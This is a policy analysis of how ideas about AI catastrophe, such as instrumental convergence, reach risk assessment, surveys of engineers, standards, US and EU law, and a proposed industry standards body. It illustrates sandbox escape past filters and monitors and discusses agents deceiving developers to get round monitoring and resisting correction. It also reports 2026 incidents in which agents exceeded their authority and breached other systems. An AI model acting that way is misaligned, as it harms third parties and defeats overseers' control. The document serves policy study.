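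The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a simple version for plants that handle nuclear fuel. An analyst gives an index to the event that starts an accident and to the failure of each safeguard that should stop it, then adds the indices. A total of −5 or lower counts as "highly unlikely", and −4 or lower as "unlikely". The indices are roughly exponents of ten, so adding them multiplies the chances.

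Here is how that might look for an invented coding agent. It tries to leave its sandbox about once in ten years (−1). A network filter misses such an attempt one time in 100 (−2), and so does a monitor that would shut the agent down (−2). The total is −5:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year.

The multiplication is correct only if the monitor is no more likely to miss an attempt that has already got past the filter. An agent clever enough to fool one safeguard may well know how to fool the other. If it gets past the monitor half the time after beating the filter, the result is

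0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005 a year,

which is 50 times higher and no longer even "unlikely". Nuclear engineers know this problem as common-cause failure, as when one flood disables two pumps, and they have ways to allow for it. But a flood doesn't look for the second pump. The right figure for the agent depends on how capable it is and what it wants, so instrumental convergence comes back into the calculation at the point where the analyst has least data.

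Aviation engineers already make an exception for faults that don't come from wear. They don't give software a failure rate in their calculations, because a programming mistake is a design fault that will recur whenever the same conditions do. Instead, they decide how rigorously developers must work based on how serious a failure would be. IEEE 1012 takes much the same approach. The second objection would therefore be familiar to an aircraft engineer, and the usual response is to stop multiplying likelihood by severity and check the software more rigorously.

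Precursors offer another source of evidence. A precursor is a lesser event that could have become a disaster, and an analyst can estimate

rate of disasters = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes a disaster.

AI researchers have begun to measure the first factor in experiments such as *Instrumental Choices*. Nobody has measured the second, and a long series of harmless incidents doesn't show that it is small. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who warned after the Challenger disaster that the damaged seals on earlier flights were signs of a danger the engineers didn't understand, and that surviving those flights did not guarantee that the next would be safe. Both factors may also change when a more capable model replaces the one that researchers measured, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect.

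Older industries don't rely solely on such estimates. A review of digital control systems for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that four industries used risk assessment to supplement deterministic analysis, never to replace it. In a deterministic analysis, engineers assume that a particular accident has begun, however unlikely it is, and show that the plant can withstand it. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to assume that its agent will try to escape the sandbox, and to show that it can't. Both sides could accept that requirement without agreeing on a probability. The developer's demonstration would become unreliable once agents could find ways out that no human tester or weaker model had tried.

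## What engineers and their trade press take the ideas to mean

An engineer who dismisses AI catastrophe may have read Omohundro's argument and found it weak, may know only a version in which robots come to hate people, or may never have come across the idea. The debate over translation depends partly on which of these is most common. If engineers know the original claim and reject it, a committee that leaves it out of a standard is probably following the profession's judgement. If they know only an altered version, their rejection is poor evidence against the original.

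### Surveys of AI researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest to testing this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew particular concepts. Respondents needed graduate-level coursework or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied.

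Of the experts, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Another 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and the remaining 16 per cent or so knew a little. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had "heard of" the idea, which makes the experts look less informed than they were. With a random sample of this size, the 63 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine points, but the real uncertainty is larger because nine in ten people didn't answer the survey.

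More of Field's respondents accepted something like the idea than knew its name. When asked whether "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs, 51 per cent agreed. But this statement alters the idea. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist shutdown, so its resistance would not be spontaneous. Somebody who had read Omohundro closely might therefore disagree with the statement, while somebody who had only seen films about killer robots might agree with it.

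Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. About 23 of the 111 respondents (21 per cent) knew the concept. Of these, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 per cent of the others. In a group of 23, that gap amounts to roughly three people.

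The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But worry about AI may have led people to learn the term, rather than the reverse, because people who already worry have more reason to read about it. The sample also included safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the survey, who probably knew the vocabulary and were worried already.

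A small experiment within the survey counts somewhat against Field's suggestion. Each respondent read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents liked Russell's passage best, but opinions moved only slightly towards concern, not enough to rule out chance. If people had been sceptical only because nobody had explained the argument to them, Russell's explanation should have had more effect. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people went on to the final part of the survey.

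The survey is at best a rough guide to engineers in general. Only 16 per cent of respondents worked in industry, and the averages Field reports for them are all consistent with a group of 14 people. Most civil or control engineers would not have qualified to take part. If most machine learning researchers don't know the term "instrumental convergence", most other engineers probably don't either, but they may know parts of the problem under other names. Engineers who design emergency stops, for example, have probably thought more about off switches than most NeurIPS authors have.

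The industry respondents averaged 3.36 on self-preservation drives, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This was almost the same as the academics' average and not far below the safety researchers' 3.71. But on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, the industry respondents averaged 3.57 and the safety researchers 1.57. The industry respondents may therefore doubt what such drives would lead to, rather than whether they would exist. Thorstad likewise doubts that agents would go as far as disempowering humanity.

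Larger surveys have measured opinions about catastrophe but not knowledge of the arguments for it. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent put existential risks first when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. The research group AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and half of its respondents answered 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Both results could be right, because someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about fake news this year.

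The wording of a survey can also affect who answers it. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Dietterich read the questions and declined because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Refusals like his remove informed critics from the sample.

### Surveys of engineers

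Surveys of engineers are mostly about their work. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) also reports that nearly nine in ten still check AI's calculations by hand. This is a sensible precaution against mistakes such as a wrong figure for the load on a beam, but it would not catch an agent that calculated the load correctly and also gave itself access to the company's payment system.

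Engineers Australia asked engineers to name AI's most significant impact on the profession. Australian Manufacturing's *Engineers cite productivity as AI's biggest impact on profession, survey finds* reports that 67 per cent chose productivity and efficiency, 22 per cent job disruption, 7 per cent security and 4 per cent innovation. These four answers total 100 per cent, and none of them is catastrophic risk. That isn't evidence that engineers dismiss the risk, because they would have little reason to mention human extinction when asked about their profession.

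IMechE's *THE PROMISE AND PERIL OF AI* reports that the Institution of Mechanical Engineers and its magazine found most engineers felt positive about AI, although respondents also warned that many in the profession could lose out. In *73% of Irish adults worried about AI-led job losses*, Engineers Ireland says it wants AI to remain a tool that supports engineers' judgement. Field also used the word "tool" for one of two clusters of belief among AI experts, in which AI is a controllable tool rather than an uncontrollable agent. But Engineers Ireland was saying how people should use AI, not predicting what AI will become.

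No one seems to have surveyed engineers on whether they have heard of instrumental convergence or whether they expect AI systems to resist shutdown.

### Comments on the IEEE's safety proposals

The public comments that IEEE collected in 2018 on version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design* are more useful in one respect, because the commenters were responding to a document that stated the convergence claim. They chose to comment, so they don't represent the profession, and sixteen entries came from groups at a single university whose members included many engineering students.

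Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, argued that autonomous systems are a subset of automated ones, so the rules that already make automation dependable should extend to them with some adaptation. Vlad cited GAMAB, a French railway safety principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. In Vlad's view, engineers who started from scratch would repeat mistakes for which others had "paid dearly with accidents". This is good advice for a driverless train, but GAMAB is harder to apply to a machine with no comparable predecessor, which is the kind Bostrom had in mind.

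Vlad also pointed out that stopping is not always safe. An aircraft's flight management system can cause an accident by failing to operate, so it has to "operate safe" in a backup or degraded mode. The AGI committee had explained graceful failure as safe shutdown, which would be the wrong response for such a system.

The point also complicates corrigibility. If a flight computer ignores a command to stop, an inspector can't tell from that alone whether it is protecting the passengers or its own objective. In another comment, Vlad suggested a manual bypass that would let users take over tasks that humans can do. An inspector could then test whether the computer hands over control instead of whether it stops. But Vlad recognised that people build some AI systems because the problem is too hard for humans, and a bypass may not help with those.

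Vlad regarded AI as "just an extremely advanced form of automation", ethically neutral like a knife. He thought a robot's owner would set its values as parameters and be responsible for them. An engineer who thinks of a robot this way will look for wrong settings and may not consider that it could adopt a sub-goal nobody set. Vlad thought the risk of human extinction was high anyway because of other disasters that people cause, and he hoped general AI might help prevent them.

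Several commenters wrote about the AGI chapter directly, and Intel's experts went through it almost page by page. They objected to its vagueness rather than its subject, and their own suggested wording warned that AI systems "could become both dangerous and difficult to control". The chapter quoted Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should serve all humanity, which they called "ultimately unhelpful" because a developer could easily appear to satisfy it. They wanted anyone who claimed such a benefit to publish measurable criteria for it, which would let outsiders check the claim. But Intel also asked IEEE to avoid words like "shall" and to present its recommendations as voluntary.

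Intel came closest to the convergence claim in its comment on the page about badly specified objectives. The chapter attributed undesirable behaviour to incorrect or imprecise objectives, and Intel replied that even well-designed systems can behave unpredictably. Omohundro would have agreed that ordinary careful design is not enough. But Intel's evidence was adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a system misread them, such as a picture of a panda that it classifies as a gibbon. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, understands its situation and acts on it. An engineer who followed Intel's comment would test for errors of perception and could miss the incentive Omohundro described.

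Cathy Cobey, a partner at the accountancy firm EY, responded to the committee's advice that a good outcome should not depend on virtuous operators. Cobey thought this would be difficult when a developer hands over code that the operator can modify, and suggested contract terms, continued ownership of the code and monitoring of its use. GoodAI, a company that works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), wanted IEEE to add the danger of a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy first. It mentioned "existential risks to humanity" and asked the teams building AGI to discuss ways of cooperating and overseeing one another. GoodAI kept the original idea nearly intact, but its staff already worked in the field where the idea came from.

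Manfred Bürger, who had led a nuclear reactor safety department at the University of Stuttgart, wrote one of the longest submissions. He did not discuss the AGI chapter, but he raised a related worry. He doubted that engineers could make systems safe by building human values into them, because systems that teach themselves could develop "contrary features" anyway. He wanted trained teams to keep permanent control, supported by a safety culture and independent institutions. He also wanted society to decide first whether it needed the machine at all. Dobbe later made much the same case for judging the whole system rather than the model. Neither considered an agent that might work against the team supervising it.

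Yannick Fourastier of the train and aircraft maker Bombardier and Bob Donaldson proposed that every autonomous system should have a known purpose, an accountable business owner, and built-in precautions against unsafe changes while it is running. To an engineer, this is ordinary configuration control, which prevents anyone from altering a system without approval. But keeping its goals unchanged is also one of the five things Bostrom expected a capable agent to pursue. The proposal is safe if people control changes to the system's purpose, but if the system controls them itself, it might also resist a correction from its owner.

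None of these commenters mentioned the convergence claim. They may have agreed with it, thought it irrelevant to their work, or overlooked it, since it took up one sentence in a paragraph about something else. Their comments do show that engineers who chose to read about AI safety were willing to discuss dangerous and uncontrollable systems, mostly in terms of failure modes and remedies they already knew.

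### Versions in the trade press

Most engineers will never read a draft from an IEEE committee, and may learn about AI risk from magazines and websites. Searches for coverage of AI risk and AI standards found three pieces from engineering outlets that are useful to compare: The Engineer's *Poll*, Electronic Specifier's *How do you standardise AI ethics?* and IEEE Computer Society's *AI Is Everywhere—Can Standards Catch Up?*. Two more come from outside the engineering press: AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* and Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. The sample is not random and includes nothing from IEEE Spectrum or Communications of the ACM, the best-known magazine for computer scientists, so it can illustrate how the ideas change but not how often each change happens.

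| Article | Original idea | Version in the article | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Engineer | An existential threat could wipe out humanity or ruin its future | An "existential threat" could leave engineers on the scrapheap | Substitution |
| Electronic Specifier | Capable systems may seek resources and resist shutdown | AI ethics consists of transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Omission |
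| IEEE Computer Society | People may be unable to correct a capable system | People should stay in the loop and be accountable | Omission of the reason why they might fail |
| AI Frontiers | Intelligence doesn't imply good goals, and different goals lead to similar sub-goals | The same two premises, followed by doubts about whether today's models fit them | None |
| Human Progress | Having a goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid shutdown | Machines will "inevitably" develop a survival drive, as living things did | Substitution of the cause |

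The Engineer was asking readers whether they feared for their jobs, so "existential threat" mainly meant the end of a career, though "us all" in the same sentence leaves a wider meaning open. A vote that the threat was exaggerated was an opinion about employment and shouldn't be counted as one about extinction.

Electronic Specifier interviewed Patrick Murray, who manages conformity assessment at IEEE's standards arm, shortly after the chatbot Grok posted pro-Hitler messages. The article's examples of harm are those messages, biased screening of job applications and convincing fakes. The journalist accurately reported the four subjects that IEEE's certification programme rests on, and IEEE had already left out AGI before the interview. Murray also said that IEEE began looking at standards for AI ethics in 2018, but by then it had published two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* with a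 chapter on AGI. He may have been thinking of the certification programme, but a reader would not learn from the article that the chapter existed.

The IEEE Computer Society's article describes how experts reviewed the criteria behind the same programme in 2023 and 2024 because AI had grown so quickly. They put more emphasis on human oversight throughout a system's life, including after it has been modified or retired. This would help with a system that has drifted from its purpose. The article attributes the need for oversight to bias, unclear responsibility and poor transparency, so an engineer reading it would have no reason to ask whether a system might evade that oversight.

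Human Progress, a website that is optimistic about technology, rejects instrumental convergence by name. It says that people who fear a survival drive are treating machines like animals that evolved to stay alive. Omohundro's argument doesn't involve evolution, because his robot avoids shutdown in order to achieve its goal. Even HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, justifies its actions by the importance of the mission. The website concludes that properly designed systems need not develop such a drive because people control their goals. This is surprisingly close to Omohundro's view that the drives appear unless somebody counteracts them, though he thought doing so would take deliberate work.

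Thorstad states the thesis accurately and still rejects its strong form, so a sceptical engineer has not necessarily misunderstood it. A reader who rejected it after relying on Human Progress would be rejecting a claim that Omohundro didn't make. The Electronic Specifier and Computer Society articles don't raise the possibility that a system might adopt sub-goals of its own, so their readers would have no version of the thesis to judge. Unfamiliarity with the idea is probably the most common position among engineers, since most of Field's AI experts barely knew the term, but confirming this would require surveying engineers.

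## Whether the translated versions are used, and with what effect

An engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence can still make an agent safer by following a good procedure. Translation can therefore be worthwhile even if many engineers don't know the original idea, provided that companies use the translated documents and their AI systems become safer as a result. There is a fair amount of evidence about who uses the documents, but very little about whether using them makes AI systems safer.

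### Certificates for managing AI

Large developers have taken up ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Google Cloud and Microsoft also have certificates. Many smaller software companies have them too, often because business customers ask for them.

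To get a certificate, a company pays an auditing firm to examine how it manages AI. The company must assess the risks, including effects on individuals and society, and work through an annex of 38 controls on subjects such as data, documentation and suppliers. It may leave out controls that don't apply if it justifies each omission. The auditor checks that the company has done this and follows its own procedures, then returns annually for a shorter check and after three years for a full audit.

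The certificate shows customers that an auditor found a working process for the services it covers. A developer could list loss of control as a risk, rate it "low" after a meeting, name an owner, set a date to review the rating, and pass the audit without anyone testing whether its agents resist shutdown. A more careful developer might run hundreds of such tests and receive the same certificate.

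Wide use of ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore weak evidence that the original ideas have reached practice, because the standard contains so little of them. Documents that contain more of them, such as the *Safer Agentic AI Foundations*, have no certificates to count. This is partly because ISO/IEC 42001 is older, but also because companies can more easily adopt a standard that requires only a process.

### American laws that refer to standards

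A voluntary standard has more force when a law refers to it. California's *SB 53* requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists this among the items a framework must document. The law doesn't name a standard or require a developer to meet one. On a literal reading, a developer could comply by describing how it considered TS 8200 and why it found the document unhelpful.

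New York has a similar law, which was amended in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A developer that promises in its framework to follow a particular standard can therefore be penalised for not following it, which gives its lawyers a reason to limit what the framework promises. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

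New York can also give legal force to federal guidance. The state may designate a federal document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own, and a developer may then choose to follow that document instead. A developer that chooses the federal rules and then breaks them also breaks New York law. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. New York could designate these practices if they meet its standard for incident reporting.

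The law comes closer to the original ideas than most engineering standards do. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and a framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. But the evasion counts only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A gradual and peaceful transfer of power to machines would not qualify, and it would not be a harm under ISO/IEC Guide 51 either.

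The duty to report incidents is narrower still:

| Event | Does the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| An agent escapes its operators' control and somebody is injured | Yes, as loss of control |
| An agent escapes its operators' control and nobody is hurt | Not as loss of control |
| An agent deceives its developer in order to get round monitoring | Only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk |
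| An agent does the same in a test designed to provoke it | Not under the clause on deception |
| Somebody steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not under the clause on weights |

The clause on deception is the most faithful to Omohundro and to Soares and colleagues, because it may require a developer to report an agent that works against its overseers even if no one has been hurt yet. Reporting depends on the developer noticing the deception and judging how much it raises the risk.

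The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal agency should be able not only to read frameworks but also to start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the result. The group preferred the version of the New York bill that legislators had passed earlier that year, which barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The 2026 amendment replaced that version with duties to publish, follow and report. California's legislators had acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care and not on transparency alone.

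Outsiders may also find it hard to check what a developer has adopted. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

### Europe's late standards

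The European Union gives standards a stronger legal role. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations for a "harmonised standard" on a legal requirement. Once the Commission has cited the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirement. A company can comply by other means, but it then has to show that it meets the requirement.

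JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, does this work for the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, such as letting a small group finish the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

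Part of the delay comes from a disagreement about risk. The Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in 2024 that the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO's existing guidance starts from risks to an organisation's objectives. JTC 21 has therefore had to write its own quality management standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act.

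In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 per cent of the 143 committee members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, compared with 9 per cent from civil society. These figures support the worry that industry has more people on the committee, but they don't show who won any particular argument. National standards bodies, not individual experts, also cast the formal votes. For ideas about catastrophic risk, it may matter more whether anyone on the committee knows the literature, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on such risks, takes part.

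Even if the committee had met its deadline, its standards would have had little effect on the risks Bostrom described, because the standards it is writing are for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules. Until there is a harmonised standard for those rules, developers can rely on the EU's Code of Practice, which includes an entry on loss of control.

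### A standards body run by developers

The companies that build frontier models have meanwhile decided to write their own standards. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokerage firms and oversees them under a government agency's supervision. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

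The plan no longer includes a supervising agency. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch by early 2027 under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

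Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, that the working group had not decided who could join, or whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce.

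In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, OpenAI asked the United States to lead an international effort to set AI standards through CAISI and similar institutes abroad. It concentrated on "recursive self-improvement", its term for AI systems taking over more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI wants shared ways to measure how much research AI does inside a company without human involvement, and rules about which automated research should trigger immediate human review (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). It also wants common severity levels for incidents. An OpenAI official said these should cover incidents in testing as well as in real use (Curi 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). The standards would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to put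 them into law.

### Whether developers would keep the original meaning

People who know the older ideas well would probably have more influence in such a body than in most ISO committees. Hassabis wanted tests for deceptive capabilities. 李 names Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, among the possible scientific advisers, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. People who knew the older ideas well were also behind IEEE's first chapter on artificial general intelligence, which kept close to the original concepts.

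OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It regards full safety cases as a distant aim. Its guidelines cover investigations of "misalignment incidents" and apply while a model's tendencies are still forming, long before an inspector would test a stop button.

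But developers can change the meaning too. Omohundro argued that a capable system would have its own reason to improve itself, whatever its goal. OpenAI uses "self-improvement" for much the same process, except that a company assigns the work, and the danger is that people will no longer understand research they are supposed to oversee. A regulator could learn that AI does 60 per cent of a company's research and still not know whether any system would seek more of that work for itself.

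A faithful definition can also come with a lax requirement. A developer might define deception exactly as an alignment researcher would, then set the pass mark low enough that its next model is certain to pass.

Most criticism of the plan concerns this conflict of interest. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Kat Duffy compare it to the way banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Their objection is stronger now because the proposal no longer includes the federal supervisor it had when they wrote in July. FINRA addresses the conflict by having more public governors than industry ones on its board, though the public governors can acquire conflicts of their own.

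They would keep industry money away from whoever defines "safe" and "tested", and let companies pay for shared testing equipment instead. They also note that independent evaluators can examine only what they are allowed to see, which each company now decides release by release. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. Security researchers often accept the same condition, so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is repaired. The delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a model deceives its operators and customers are still using it.

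Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the competing Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. 李 reports a related fear that the authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models. A large company can afford a demanding test more easily than a small one, so a strict standard might serve both safety and the founders' commercial interests.

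Industry influences existing committees too. Companies supply many of JTC 21's experts, and OpenAI takes part in SC 42, the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that assessors can check, according to the company's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The proposed authority differs in that three developers would create it, probably pay for it and be the first companies it assessed.

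### What certification has achieved elsewhere

No one seems to have published a study that separates the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 on safety from the kind of company that seeks a certificate. Research on older standards shows why the separation matters. Suppose certified factories have four accidents a year and others have eight. The certificate may have halved the number, or careful factories may have been the ones that applied. Researchers therefore often compare changes:

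effect = (after − before) for certified sites − (after − before) for similar uncertified sites.

If the certified factories already had four accidents before they applied and the others had eight, the estimated effect is zero.

In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 companies in California, David Levine and Michael Toffel matched companies that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. For ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that certified American facilities reduced their pollution more than others. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann reported in 2011 that, among certified facilities, those that carried out the standard thoroughly performed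 better than those that carried it out badly. Management standards can therefore help, but it is hard to tell which companies they have helped from certification alone.

The American chemical industry offers the closest precedent for a body that developers run themselves. It started the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At that time the programme had no real penalties for members that ignored its codes. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent. But in a separate study they found that membership prevented roughly three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

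One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If that is right, a developers' authority should do best on failures that cost developers money, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. A catastrophe would mainly hurt people outside the company, so it resembles pollution more than an explosion. The analogy is imperfect because the worst catastrophes would destroy the developer too.

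The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

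This result strongly supports the advice that AI auditors should not be paid by the companies they audit. But it also depended on rechecking, which is simple when someone can put a second instrument in the same chimney. An auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only during tests does not yet have a comparable way to check.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. For a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers could decide for themselves whether it covered their tools. The clauses in the RAISE Act that depend on a developer's own judgement could create similar uncertainty.

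### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authority at companies that had published safety frameworks, and some broke into other organisations' systems. Publishing a framework is therefore not enough to keep an agent within bounds. But these incidents don't show that standards fail, because a framework is a company's own policy and may not include the relevant standard, and because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the frameworks.

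Counting the incidents that companies disclose doesn't solve the problem:

disclosed incidents = sessions × incidents per session × share noticed × share disclosed.

A good monitoring standard could easily make a company look worse, because a developer that notices more of its incidents has more to disclose. For example, one developer might have 20 incidents in a million agent sessions and notice half of them, while another has 100 in a million and notices 5 per cent. If both disclose everything they notice, the first will disclose 10 incidents and the second five. The public would think the first developer was twice as dangerous, when its agents misbehave a fifth as often. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September while introducing a new process for staff to report them, so later counts may rise because of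 that process alone.

Better reporting would help researchers estimate the missing terms. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara recommends that governments require reports of near misses, including those during training and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones. In Kara's main example, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the breach fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU, but the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

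Common severity levels, like those OpenAI proposes, would make companies' incident reports comparable. Researchers would also need to know how many sessions each company ran and which standards it had adopted at the time. New York's annual incident reports, which begin in January 2028, are unlikely to include these details because the state will publish only anonymised and aggregated information.
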